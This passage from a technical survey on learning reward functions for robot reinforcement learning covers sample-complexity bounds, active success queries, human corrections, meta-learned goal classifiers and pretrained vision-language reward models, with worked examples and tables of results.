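The two AGILE tasks needed far more examples than the drawer task. A simulator can generate them with almost no effort, but a person arranging and photographing one state every ten seconds would need 22 hours for 8,000 examples and 361 hours for 130,000.

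### What a clean test can prove

These experiments don't say how many examples a new task will need. A test on examples kept out of training can at least limit how wrong the finished classifier is. Suppose it accepts all n held-out success examples. If its true false-negative rate were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

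The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. With 95% confidence, the false-negative rate is below this value.

| Held-out successes, all accepted | Upper limit on false-negative rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single rejection among 100 examples raises the limit from 3.0% to about 4.7%. The limit also requires the examples to be independent. The 250 frames from 50 recordings in the earlier example are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, so the limit is about 5.5% rather than the 1.2% that 250 independent frames would give.

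The same formula describes how well a set of examples covers the ways to succeed. A slot that accounts for more than 3/n of the expert's successes has at least a 95% chance of appearing among n random examples. So a hundred pictures will probably include any given slot that the expert uses more than 3% of the time, but they may not include a slot that only the robot uses.

Success examples can't put an upper bound on the false-positive rate, because a classifier that accepts every image gets them all right. Testing on failures can. If the classifier rejects about 3,000 independent failures without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. If it accepts one, the test needs about 4,700 failures. At one failure per 12-second attempt, collecting 3,000 takes ten hours of robot time, and someone has to confirm that they are failures.

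Even this guarantee applies only to the kinds of failure in the test, in the same proportions. Suppose the classifier always accepts a leaning book, but leaning books make up only one in 10,000 of the current policy's failures. The probability that 3,000 random failures include none is

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

The classifier would then probably pass, and the error would show up only in a test on the trained policy's failures.

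The 3/n rule also assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the classifier. A related bound covers the choice itself. Suppose a learner picks one of M candidate classifiers, from a list fixed in advance, because it accepts all n training successes. With 95% confidence, its false-negative rate is below q if

n ≥ (ln M + 3) / q

For q = 5%, the formula gives 60 examples for a single candidate and about 200 for a choice among 1,000. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, for which the formula gives about 440 million examples. That many would be sufficient, but the drawer experiment shows that far fewer can work. The bound doesn't account for anything that makes some settings more likely than others, such as earlier training on photographs. It does suggest why Sapora and colleagues' search over short reward programs could succeed with eight trajectories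 per task, although the bound requires the candidates to be fixed in advance and their language model revised them using the data.

### What the theorems on inverse reinforcement learning count

Theorists have also proved bounds on the data needed to recover an expert's reward. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) gives a number of samples that is sufficient, and *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives a number that is necessary. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) bounds the number of samples needed to find every reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

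In the main theorems of all three, the samples are observations of the environment, not demonstrations. Each sample records a state, the action the robot took there and the state it ended up in. The learner already knows what the expert does in every state. It needs the samples because an expert's choice is informative only if the learner knows what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

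Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. In the 2019 result, a sufficient number of samples is

m ≥ (64 / αβ²) · [ ((S − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)² ]² · ln(4SA / δ)

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and β measures how clearly the expert's action beats the alternatives under a suitable reward. Every state must be reachable from the starting state in one step with probability at least α. Komanduru and Honorio summarise the growth as S² log(SA), with a further factor of 1/β². But the probabilities of reaching the S states sum to 1, so α is at most 1/S. The requirement therefore grows at least as fast as S³ log(SA), unless the learner can choose any starting state.

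The constants are large too. For one of the paper's test problems, with seven states, seven actions, a discount of 0.1 and β of about 0.0032, the formula requires at least 1.4 billion observations for 95% confidence.

The 2021 lower bound grows as S log S. On a specially constructed family of problems, any method fails at least half the time if the number of observations is no more than

m = (S − 1)(½ ln S − ln 2)(1 − √(S / (2(S − 1)))) + 1

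For 1,000 states this is about 800. Metelli and colleagues describe the result as a number of trajectories, but in the proof, m is the length of a single trajectory.

Metelli and colleagues' own lower bound is much higher because their learner has to recover the whole set of compatible rewards to within ε. For an episode of H steps in an environment whose rules don't change over time, the expected number of samples is at least

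(1/512) · (H²SA / ε²) · ( ½ ln(1/δ) + S/5 )

for some problem of that size. If the rules can change from step to step, H³ replaces H² and the constant is 1/1024. They also show that sampling every state and action equally often comes within logarithmic factors of the bound. With 1,000 states, six actions, 120 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, it comes to 3.4 billion samples, or almost 11 years of experience at ten steps a second. None of these samples is a demonstration.

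Neither result sets a minimum number of success examples for a goal classifier, which is shown good states directly and doesn't have to infer them from the expert's choices. An example from Metelli and colleagues, adapted here to the shelf, shows how much this helps. Suppose the expert's push shelves the book slightly more often than it knocks it down, while another push does each equally often. The expert's choice then implies that a shelved book is better. But if the learner's estimates are slightly wrong, and it thinks the expert's push knocks the book down more often than it shelves it, the same choice implies that a fallen book is better. When rewards depend only on the state, as a goal classifier's do, an arbitrarily small error about the environment can reverse the conclusion, a mistake that a picture labelled as a success rules out.

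The bounds don't show that a few success examples are enough, either. They assume a list of states that the learner can already tell apart, so they leave out the problem of recognising success in a camera image.

### Bounds that do count demonstrations

Komanduru and Honorio contrast their aim with that of an earlier work by Abbeel and Ng, which sought a policy almost as good as the expert's under an unknown true reward. This can take surprisingly few demonstrations if the reward is a weighted sum of features that someone has already programmed. Suppose there are F features, each with a value between 0 and 1 for a whole attempt, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. A policy that matches the expert's average on every feature to within ε then earns a reward within ε of the expert's. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, estimating all F averages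 this accurately with 95% confidence takes at most

N = ln(2F / 0.05) / (2ε²)

demonstrations. With ε = 0.1, that is about 300 for ten features and 530 for 1,000, and the number of states doesn't matter. For the book task, however, someone would have to program a feature for whether the book is in a slot, which is the goal classifier's job.

Without such features, the requirement is much higher. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, consider a learner with N recordings of an expert, each H steps long. If it knows nothing else about the environment, its loss of reward compared with the expert grows, in the worst case, as

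S · H² / N

An informal argument explains the form of the bound. At any given step, the probability that the expert is in a state missing from the recordings is at most about S/N. Over H steps, the probability of meeting such a state is at most about SH/N. After that, the learner may choose wrongly at every step and lose up to H in reward.

If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, the same argument bounds the probability of failure at about SH/N. With 1,000 states and 120 steps, bringing this bound down to 10% takes 1.2 million demonstrations. The bound is for a learner that must see every state separately. Neural networks often need far fewer demonstrations because they treat similar states alike. Zhou and colleagues' policy, for example, succeeded in about 39% of trials after 100 demonstrations per task.

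A robot that can practise also learns how the environment responds to its actions. In the theory's ideal case, the learner knows everything about the environment except the reward. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most of the order of S · H^1.5 / N, an improvement by a factor of √H, or about 11 for 120 steps. An earlier analysis, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), gives the bound H · √(S/N), which is better when there are fewer than SH demonstrations. With 1,000 states, 120 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constants, the earlier bound limits the loss to about a third of the maximum reward, while the S · H^1.5 / N bound exceeds the maximum and so guarantees nothing.

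Even if the learner knows the environment completely, the loss can't always shrink faster than H^1.5 / N, because the learner has to do well under any reward the expert might have had. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the loss can stop depending on the task length H if the learner knows more about the reward. When reward comes only at the last step and the expert is known to be optimal, their algorithm achieves a loss on the order of 1/N. If the expert may be suboptimal, no algorithm can guarantee even √H / N with high probability. The 1/N result holds for problems with three states, so it can't be used to calculate how many demonstrations a robot needs. But its assumptions are close to those made when taking success examples from the ends of demonstrations, where the expert is supposed to succeed and only the outcome counts.

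## Using yes-or-no labels and corrections in place of demonstrations

When only the outcome matters, a person can judge it without demonstrating the task. Someone who can't steer a robot arm to shelve a book can still tell from a picture whether the book is in its slot. Singh and colleagues used such judgments in training with a method they call reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ).

If a person labelled every state, the reward would be almost perfect, but a run on a real robot produces thousands of states. RAQ asks about a few dozen of them:

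1. Train a classifier on a small set of labelled images.
2. Let the policy practise for a fixed number of steps, with the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward.
3. Of all the states visited since the last query, show the user the one with the highest probability and ask whether it is a success.
4. Add the image and the answer to the training set, update the classifier, and go back to step 2.

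### Why ask about the highest score

Active learning methods choose which examples to label, often picking the one the classifier is least sure about. Singh and colleagues found that this rule worked poorly. They wanted to stop the policy from exploiting false positives, which doesn't require a classifier that is accurate everywhere.

Suppose the robot has visited two doubtful states since the last query. In one, the gripper half hides the slot and the classifier gives 0.5. In the other, the book leans against the front of the shelf and it gives 0.97. The rewards are about −0.7 and −0.03, so training will move the policy towards leaning the book. Asking about the leaning book, the state with the highest score, would remove that reward, while asking about the half-hidden slot would make the classifier more accurate but leave the reward in place.

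*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a real case in which a robot had to push an object onto a marker but instead learned to move its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier gave this a probability of 1.0. No image can score higher, so the rule would soon show this one to the user.

The rule also reduces the number of labels needed. In the earlier example of 300 ways to fail, a classifier with a 1% error rate would accept about three of them. Three "no" answers could remove all three, if each answer also lowers the score of similar images. Finding one of them by labelling random failures would take about 100 questions.

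The rule can't find false negatives. If the classifier gives 0.05 to an image of a book in the right-hand slot, that image is very unlikely to have the highest score, so the user never gets to label it a success. The rule can also miss a false positive. If the robot has shelved one book (scored 0.98) and leaned another (scored 0.97) since the last query, the user sees only the shelved book, and the leaning one keeps its reward. This becomes more likely as the policy improves, because most intervals between queries then contain a real success.

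### Combining queries with VICE

RAQ trains its classifier only on labelled images, which leaves out more than 99% of the robot's observations. VICE uses every state the policy visits as a negative example but needs success examples collected in advance. Singh and colleagues adapted VICE to a real robot, then combined the two methods as VICE-RAQ.

The original VICE learned only from the current policy's latest attempts. The adapted version is *off-policy*, meaning it can also learn from steps taken by earlier versions of the policy. It stores all steps in a buffer, trains the policy on them with soft actor-critic, and draws its negative examples from the same buffer. In principle, it should reweight old states to match how often the current policy visits them. Singh and colleagues skip this step because earlier work on adversarial imitation had worked without it.

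The original version also needed an action with every success example. A photograph doesn't include one, so the adapted version samples an action from the current policy.

In the combined method, by contrast, queries help only by adding success examples. An image labeled "yes" joins those examples, but a "no" changes nothing because VICE already treats every visited state as a negative.

Even one "yes" can matter. Suppose none of the 80 initial examples shows a book in the third slot, but 1% of the states in the buffer do. The optimal discriminator output for the third slot is then 0, by the formula D = p_E / (p_E + p_π). After one "yes", the slot makes up 1 in 81 of the success examples, or 1.2%, and the optimal output rises to 0.55. But the user is asked about an image of the third slot only if it scores highest in its interval. The network must therefore already treat the third slot as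 similar to the others, despite being trained to reject it.

To keep the classifier's output from jumping abruptly between 0 and 1, Singh and colleagues used *mixup*, a technique that trains the classifier on blends of two images:

s̃ = λ s₁ + (1 − λ) s₂

ỹ = λ y₁ + (1 − λ) y₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are images, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 30% shelved book and 70% empty table looks like a double exposure, and its label is 0.3. Training on such blends pushes the classifier's output to change gradually from one kind of image to the other. In simulation, mixup greatly improved results on two tasks and slightly worsened them on a third.

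### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The simulated tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and picking up a tennis ball. Each started with ten success images, and Singh and colleagues ran every method five times. VICE-RAQ solved the pushing task in every run, succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the door, and did much better than the other methods on the ball. Off-policy VICE without queries also solved the pushing task every time but failed in some door runs. Training with a true success signal that gave no partial credit did worse than VICE-RAQ on all three tasks. The researchers chose some settings separately for each method and task, which again requires a measure of true success.

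On the real robot, the arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and shelve a book. The policy's only input was camera images, and each task started with 80 success images. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

| | Pushing | Draping | Shelving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot steps | 6,200 | 25,000 | 19,000 |
| Share of steps labelled | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
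| Training time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RAQ | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Off-policy VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The frozen classifier failed on every task. Only VICE-RAQ, which combines queries with negatives taken from the policy's own states, succeeded on all of them. For pushing, adding queries raised the number of successes in ten trials from 0 to 10. "No" answers have no effect in VICE-RAQ, so this gain came from at most 25 extra success images. For shelving, queries alone did not help, and the classifier needed the policy's own states as negatives.

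These results are less certain than they look. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and both RAQ and VICE varied a lot between runs in simulation. No experiment gave off-policy VICE 105 success images from the start, so the extra images may have helped because they came from the robot's own experience, or simply because there were more of them.

It is also hard to say how much work the queries saved, because the figures for VICE differ. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that it needs around 50,000 success examples for image tasks and in another that it needs up to several thousand, while Singh writes of thousands. Fu and colleagues used 1,000 and 10,000 on their two image tasks. Depending on the figure, 80 examples could be about 12 times fewer or about 600 times fewer. None of these figures is a measured minimum, and off-policy VICE learned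 to drape the cloth from 80 images without any queries.

Yes-or-no questions seem to take less human effort than another kind of feedback, in which people compare two clips of behaviour and choose the better one. According to Singh and colleagues, an earlier study of that approach needed about a thousand answers even in simulation. Comparisons are also hard to make early in training, when both clips may show equally bad attempts.

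### Taking over the controls

In the shelving and draping tasks, the robot began with the book or cloth already in its gripper and could succeed by trial and error. Trial and error is much less likely to work in precise assembly. HIL-SERL, the system that Luo and colleagues developed for such tasks, has a human operator take over during training when the robot gets stuck or is about to fail. The operator uses a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves the arm in all directions, and then returns control to the robot.

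A correction contains more information than a label because it shows what to do from the state the policy has reached. HIL-SERL stores the corrected steps twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience, and draws half of every training batch from each store. If the first store holds 4,000 steps and the second 32,000, a demonstrated step is sampled eight times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

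The reward still comes from a classifier trained beforehand, not from the operator's actions, so the policy can depart from the corrections if it finds a faster way. For the same reason, corrections can't fix a faulty reward. If the classifier accepts a leaning book, an operator can stop the robot from leaning it this time, but the policy will still earn the reward the next time it leans the book. Luo and colleagues deal with such errors by collecting extra images of false positives and false negatives for the classifier.

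The methods need quite different supervision for each task:

| | VICE-RAQ | HIL-SERL | PAKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success images | 80 | about 200 | about 1,500 |
| Failure images | none | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Demonstrations | none | 20–30 | 20 |
| Labels during training | 25–75 | none, except on one task | none |
| Corrections | none | frequent at first, falling to zero | frequent at first, then fewer |

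The exception was whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where a person judged every attempt. Each attempt lasted 20 steps and training took 10,000 steps, so the person gave about 500 labels in an hour and a quarter. That is about one label every nine seconds, which is feasible when a glance at the tower is enough to judge an attempt. The policy, which also learned from 30 demonstrations, succeeded in all 100 test trials.

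HIL-SERL was trained separately on 12 tasks and reached 100% success on all of them, with 100 trials each. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6. On ten of the tasks, Luo and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, which copies demonstrations and corrections instead of using them for reinforcement learning. They gave both methods the same number of attempts and aimed for a similar number of corrections, and HG-DAgger averaged 54% success.

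They also tested whether more demonstrations could replace the corrections:

| Human input besides the classifier's training images | Inserting a memory module | Fitting a car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| The usual HIL-SERL procedure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the memory module and dashboard tasks, ten times the usual number of demonstrations didn't make up for missing corrections. Demonstrations show the states an expert passes through, but these tasks require the robot to recover from a slightly wrong angle or a jammed pin. Flipping is a quick movement that the robot mostly plans in advance, so there is less to correct.

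Corrections can also do harm. Luo and colleagues advise operators not to keep giving long corrections that end in success, especially early in training. Such corrections make the learner overestimate the value of the states the policy reaches, presumably because it counts the operator's successes as the policy's.

### How many corrections are needed

Johannsmeier and Narang changed how the operator gives corrections. With PAKT, the operator holds down a button and pushes the arm by hand. The robot turns the force into motion within the same speed limits that apply to the policy, so the operator can't show it a movement that the policy could never reproduce. PAKT also has a better low-level controller, the program that turns each command into motor torques.

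To separate the effects of the two changes, they compared HIL-SERL, HIL-SERL with the new controller but still using a SpaceMouse, and PAKT. They again measured the amount of correction by the area under the intervention-rate curve.

| Task | Success rate (HIL-SERL / new controller / PAKT) | Amount of correction (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Peg | 100% / 100% / 100% | 6,276 / 2,690 / 980 |
| Memory module | 88% / 99% / 98% | 8,780 / 5,205 / 3,325 |
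| Test fixture | 99% / 98% / 99% | 5,937 / 2,026 / 1,342 |
| Power connector | 85% / 98% / 99% | 9,286 / 2,920 / 1,327 |

Guiding the arm by hand reduced corrections by 34% to 64% compared with using a SpaceMouse on the same controller. But on every task, the new controller accounted for most of the total reduction. The number of corrections therefore depends on more than the task and the learning method. An operator has to step in more often when the arm follows its commands poorly.

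One trained operator gave all the corrections and knew which version was running. Only the memory-module results are averaged over several training runs. The table also shows that HIL-SERL averaged 88% on the memory module in this laboratory, below its earlier perfect record, though the setups differed in several ways, including the number of classifier images.

Some recent work starts from the same number of demonstrations. *ReF-HIL*, for example, begins with 20 successful ones and adds corrections. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, reports that AutoSERL, after a single demonstration, matches HIL-SERL and outperforms SERL, HIL-SERL's predecessor without corrections, which started from 20. AutoSERL reached 100% on insertion tasks. If this holds more widely, 20 demonstrations is more a convention than a requirement. Demonstration counts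 still exclude any labels used to build the reward.

### Asking for a whole demonstration

A robot can also ask for full demonstrations and choose where they start. *Give Me an Example Like This* (Hou and Eiben, 2024) tested this with a method called EARLY on simulated tasks where an agent moves around obstacles to a destination. The reward came from the simulator, so there was no classifier.

EARLY decides when to ask by measuring how badly the agent predicts its own results. At each step, the agent has an estimate Q of the total reward still to come, and the error in that estimate is

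δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If the agent expected 500, then received −1 and now expects 420, the error δ is −81. The average size of δ over an attempt measures the agent's uncertainty about that attempt. When the latest attempt ranks among the more uncertain of the last 20 or so, the agent asks for a demonstration from the starting point of the most uncertain of those attempts. It can ask for at most 60 demonstrations.

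EARLY reached expert performance on all three tasks when the expert was a planning program. It took about 40,000 steps to do so on the easiest task. A method in which the agent asks for help with individual steps took 80,000, and one that collects all the demonstrations before training took 97,000. Neither of these two methods reached expert performance on the two harder tasks.

Eighteen people then used a joystick to demonstrate the easiest task. EARLY took them less than half as long as choosing the starting points themselves, and 28% as long as helping with individual steps. They also rated it less mentally demanding. When they chose the starting points themselves, their strategies differed. Nine spread the points evenly, for example, and four looked for critical positions.

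The time saving is convincing for this simple task. The faster learning is harder to interpret, because EARLY and the method that collected demonstrations in advance also used different learning algorithms. A fairer test would run EARLY's algorithm with randomly chosen starting points.

EARLY's rule would not catch errors in a learned reward. Suppose a policy always leans the book against the shelf and the classifier wrongly rewards it every time. The agent predicts this reward accurately, so δ is small and doesn't trigger a request for help. Uncertainty helps find where the policy hasn't yet learned what to do, while RAQ's rule finds where the reward may be wrong.

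### Does the work only move into training?

One objection to all these methods is that they postpone the expert's work rather than reduce it. Johannsmeier and Narang's operator took about four minutes per task to record 20 demonstrations with a SpaceMouse, and could in principle have left afterward. HIL-SERL, by contrast, requires someone to stay beside the robot for an hour or more.

The objection is largely right for corrections. The operator needs the same skill as for a demonstration and has to watch constantly to notice when the robot needs help. The operator may also spend longer controlling the robot during corrections than during demonstrations. If the training steps in the correction figures are robot steps, at ten a second, PAKT's 3,325 steps for the memory module come to about five and a half minutes of corrections, compared with three minutes of initial demonstrations. On the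 same assumption, the HIL-SERL version took about 15 minutes of corrections, compared with four minutes of demonstrations.

But the same work achieves more during training. At the SpaceMouse operator's pace, 200 demonstrations of inserting the memory module would take about 40 minutes, well under the hour and a half that Luo and colleagues spent training on this task. Those demonstrations led to a success rate of 48%, compared with 100% for corrections. Staying with the robot doesn't always take extra time either, because on at least five of their tasks someone already had to be there to reset the scene by hand between attempts.

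Unlike demonstrating, labeling requires neither skill at the controls nor constant attention. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a question came up every two and a half to five minutes. At five seconds per answer, the 75 questions about the book would take about six minutes, spread over three hours. The person could answer from another room, or a vision-language model could answer instead. But someone had to provide 80 success images at the start, which would take 13 minutes at ten seconds each. Together, the answers and images would take more working time than 20 demonstrations.

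The stronger limit on labels is that they help little when every attempt fails. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL never learned to insert the memory module, even though its classifier could have rewarded any success. A person asked whether each attempt had succeeded would probably have said "no" every time. On such tasks, someone has to help the robot reach its first successes before labels can help it improve.

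## Starting from pretrained models

The demonstrations, labels and corrections counted so far mostly teach a single task, and a new task needs new ones. But tasks have things in common. For both shelving a book and putting a plate in a rack, the object's position matters and the arm's doesn't. If a model learns such patterns from other tasks, a new task may need only enough examples to show which goal the user has in mind.

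### Five examples and one gradient step

Xie and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 with *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Their classifier gets five success examples of the new task and no failures. Those five examples alone aren't enough to train a classifier, since a network could fit them perfectly by accepting every image.

Let θ be the classifier's starting weights and f(o; θ) the success probability it gives to image o. For a new task, the method takes one step of gradient descent on the examples o₁ to o₅:

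θ′ = θ − α ∇ Σₖ [ −log f(oₖ; θ) ]

Here α is the step size. The step raises the output for the five examples. Which other images it affects depends on θ, so the researchers train θ as follows:

1. Pick a training task and draw a few of its success images.
2. Take the gradient step on them to get θ′.
3. Measure the errors of the classifier with weights θ′ on other images from the same task, both successes and failures.
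4. Adjust θ so that the step would have led to fewer errors.

Only step 3 uses failures, so a new task needs no failure examples. Suppose the five pictures show a fork to the right of a plate. After enough training tasks, updating the classifier on them should raise its output for other pictures with the fork on the right, but not for pictures with the fork on the left. Xie and colleagues also placed the robot's arm at random in the training images so that its position could not predict the label. This discourages the classifier from using a retracted arm as a sign of success. They chose the reward threshold on a separate set of tasks, so the user doesn't need to label failures to set it either.

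| Setting | Training tasks | Training images | Result with five success examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging two objects, real robot | 122 | 5,490 | More successes than either distance-based reward |
| Shaping a rope, simulation | 360 | 11,800 | Median error 0.27 |
| Walking to an object, simulation | 100 | 10,200 | 77.8% success |

The distance-based rewards measure how far the current image is from the nearest success example, either pixel by pixel or in a compressed form learned by a network. On the rope task they gave median errors of 0.54 and 0.59, while a reward computed from the rope's true position gave 0.16. On the walking task they led to success rates of 33% and 44%. The real robot worked with objects that were absent from the training images. About half of its failures on single arrangements came from the planning method rather than the classifier.

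The policy also exploited the classifier in the rope experiments. In most of the tasks where it did badly, it had still increased the classifier's reward. Meta-learning reduces the number of examples needed, but the classifier is still frozen. Xie and colleagues suggest adding negative examples from the policy's attempts, as VICE does.

The training images take far more work to collect than the five examples. At ten seconds per image, arranging and photographing 5,490 scenes would take about 15 hours. Singh and colleagues used 80 success images per task, so needing only five saves 75 images per task, which makes up for the training set after about 73 new tasks. This comparison is rough because the methods differ, but for a single task, such as shelving one book, taking 80 success images is clearly less work.

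### Borrowing demonstrations from related tasks

Full demonstrations can transfer between tasks too. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) starts with 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. It uses three related tasks for navigating a maze and stacking blocks, and ten for manipulating objects such as doors and drawers. The robot can practise only the target task.

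Their method, MPG, uses a discriminator that takes a demonstration and a state-action pair and estimates whether the pair comes from an expert doing the same task. The positives are expert pairs from the same task, and the negatives are expert pairs from other tasks and the policy's own steps. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy. To reward the policy's steps, it takes one of the few target demonstrations as input, so that it scores the steps for the right task. Like GAIL, it scores every step, not only the outcome.

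A discriminator gives little guidance when the robot is far from anything the expert did. MPG therefore trains a second network, p(s), to estimate how far a state is from the expert's states. Training makes p as large as possible on the states the policy visits, within two limits:

p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ

p(expert state) = 0

If the robot has found a path from some state to an expert state in three steps, the limits keep p at or below 3ζ there. Maximising p pushes it up to the limit set by the shortest such path. The full reward, with d as the discriminator's output, is

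r = d(sₜ, aₜ) + λ [ p(sₜ) − p(sₜ₊₁) ]

With the paper's settings of ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, each step towards the expert's states adds about 0.1.

MPG averaged a success rate of 81.2% over nine simulated tasks and had the highest rate on eight of them. The next best method on average, which copies actions and takes a demonstration as input, reached 40.7%, and GAIL reached 35.9%. A discriminator trained on the same demonstrations and then frozen reached 14.6%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to the policy exploiting it. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the frozen discriminator also lacked the distance term.

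Block stacking improved when the number of related tasks in the set rose from two to four, but not when it rose again to eight. The networks received positions instead of camera images. Most runs took about 7 million steps, or eight days at ten steps a second.

Recording more demonstrations of the target task would have worked about as well. On five of the nine tasks, Liu and Zhang also gave 200 target demonstrations to three standard imitation methods, which averaged 70% success (one of them on an easier version of the tasks). MPG averaged 74% on the same five tasks with few target demonstrations. At the pace of Johannsmeier and Narang's operator, 200 demonstrations take 24 to 40 minutes to record and 2,000 take four to seven hours. Borrowing therefore makes sense only when recordings of related tasks already exist.

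### A reward model for any instruction

A *pretrained reward model* takes the idea further by accepting any task that a user can describe in words, without an example from the user. Given an instruction and a video of an attempt, it outputs a score.

To train one, Lee and Wagenmaker drew on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. They took at most 1,200 episodes from each of its component datasets. Nearly all of these recordings show success, so they have the same gap as a single expert's recordings, on a larger scale. The researchers manufactured failures from them in two ways:

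- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failure at cleaning the pot, and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf.
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that it ended before the task was finished.

Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model discarded examples whose score, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success), didn't fit the video. A second source, RoboArena, added robots' real successes and failures, which people had scored. Lee and Wagenmaker used the resulting 45,072 scored episodes to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model.

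The test set had 2,831 episodes that a person had checked, with task descriptions that didn't appear in training. RoboReward-8B was off by 0.665 points on average on the five-point scale. The same model without the robot training was off by 0.892, and the best of the general models tested, GPT-5 mini from August 2025, was off by 0.691. Accuracy varied greatly between robots, and the average error on recordings from one two-armed robot was 1.394.

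Training the 4-billion-parameter model without the manufactured failures raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450, even though the training set still included the real failures from RoboArena, which all come from one type of robot. With the changed instructions but without the shortened videos, the error was 1.075.

Both tricks start from a video of an expert succeeding, so neither can produce a video of a book slipping out of its slot or leaning in front of it. In *CriticHack*'s experiment, RoboReward-8B made wrong-drawer failures more common, even though changing the instruction should at least teach the model to distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

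Lee and Wagenmaker also trained policies on a real robot arm, starting from a policy that had learned many tasks from demonstrations. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person's yes or no | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model built for reasoning about robots. RoboReward-8B clearly helped on both tasks. It did worse than human judgment, but with 20 trials that difference could be due to chance.

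Training ran for 6,000 steps with at most 70 steps per episode, so there were at least 86 episodes. At five seconds per judgment, judging 86 episodes takes about seven minutes. For a single task, the person who gave the better reward therefore did little more work than someone recording 20 or 30 demonstrations. The model saves work because nobody has to watch the robot, and this saving grows with the number of tasks and robots.

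In simulation, Lee and Wagenmaker found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that accuracy on held-out data is a useful guide to reward quality. This is compatible with *CriticHack* because the two results measure different things. The simulated comparison used versions of one model at different stages of training, and many kinds of error shrink together as training goes on. Average accuracy can therefore rank reward models roughly without revealing one failure that a particular model rewards.

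### Reading the reward from a general model

If a general vision-language model already recognises finished tasks, it might not need robot training at all. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, test this by showing such a model a video, followed by a statement that the robot in it completes the instructed task. The model then has to continue the text with a judgment of the statement. Instead of letting it write an answer, the method reads off the probability that the next word is "True":

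rₜ = log p( "True" | video up to time t, instruction )

This is the logarithmic reward of an ordinary goal classifier, with the word "True" in place of the label y = 1. The general model's weights do not change.

Reading a probability from the model works better than prompting it to write a number. An earlier method, GVL, shuffles the frames of a video and prompts the model to write a completion percentage for each. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the order of GVL's percentages had a correlation of only 0.32 with the frames' original order, while TOPReward's scores reached 0.94.

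For detecting success, Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate score. It combines how much the balance between "True" and "False" shifts from the early part of the video to the late part with the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. They tested it on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 0.965 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.939 |
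| Robometer, 4 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| GVL with Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.728 |

Robometer, the reward model from the drawer experiment, did go through reward training. It outputs progress and success separately, and this comparison uses the success output. The results come from a competing team, and the gap between 0.939 and 0.930 is small for 279 videos.

An AUROC of 0.965 means that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. Suppose the scores of successes and failures each follow a bell curve with the same spread. A reward cut-off that accepts 90% of successes then also accepts about 10% of failures. If the policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, as Lee and Wagenmaker's did before training on the monkey task, 1,000 attempts give 45 true rewards and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of the rewards are false. Reducing the false positive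 rate to 1% would mean rejecting about 40% of successes.

Choosing a threshold is a separate problem. On 150 successful videos, the basic score averaged −1.68 (a probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. The gap is wide, but a threshold of 0.85, which suits Johannsmeier and Narang's classifiers, would reject many of these successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it doesn't help to choose one. Someone has to label attempts to set a threshold, or use the score without one.

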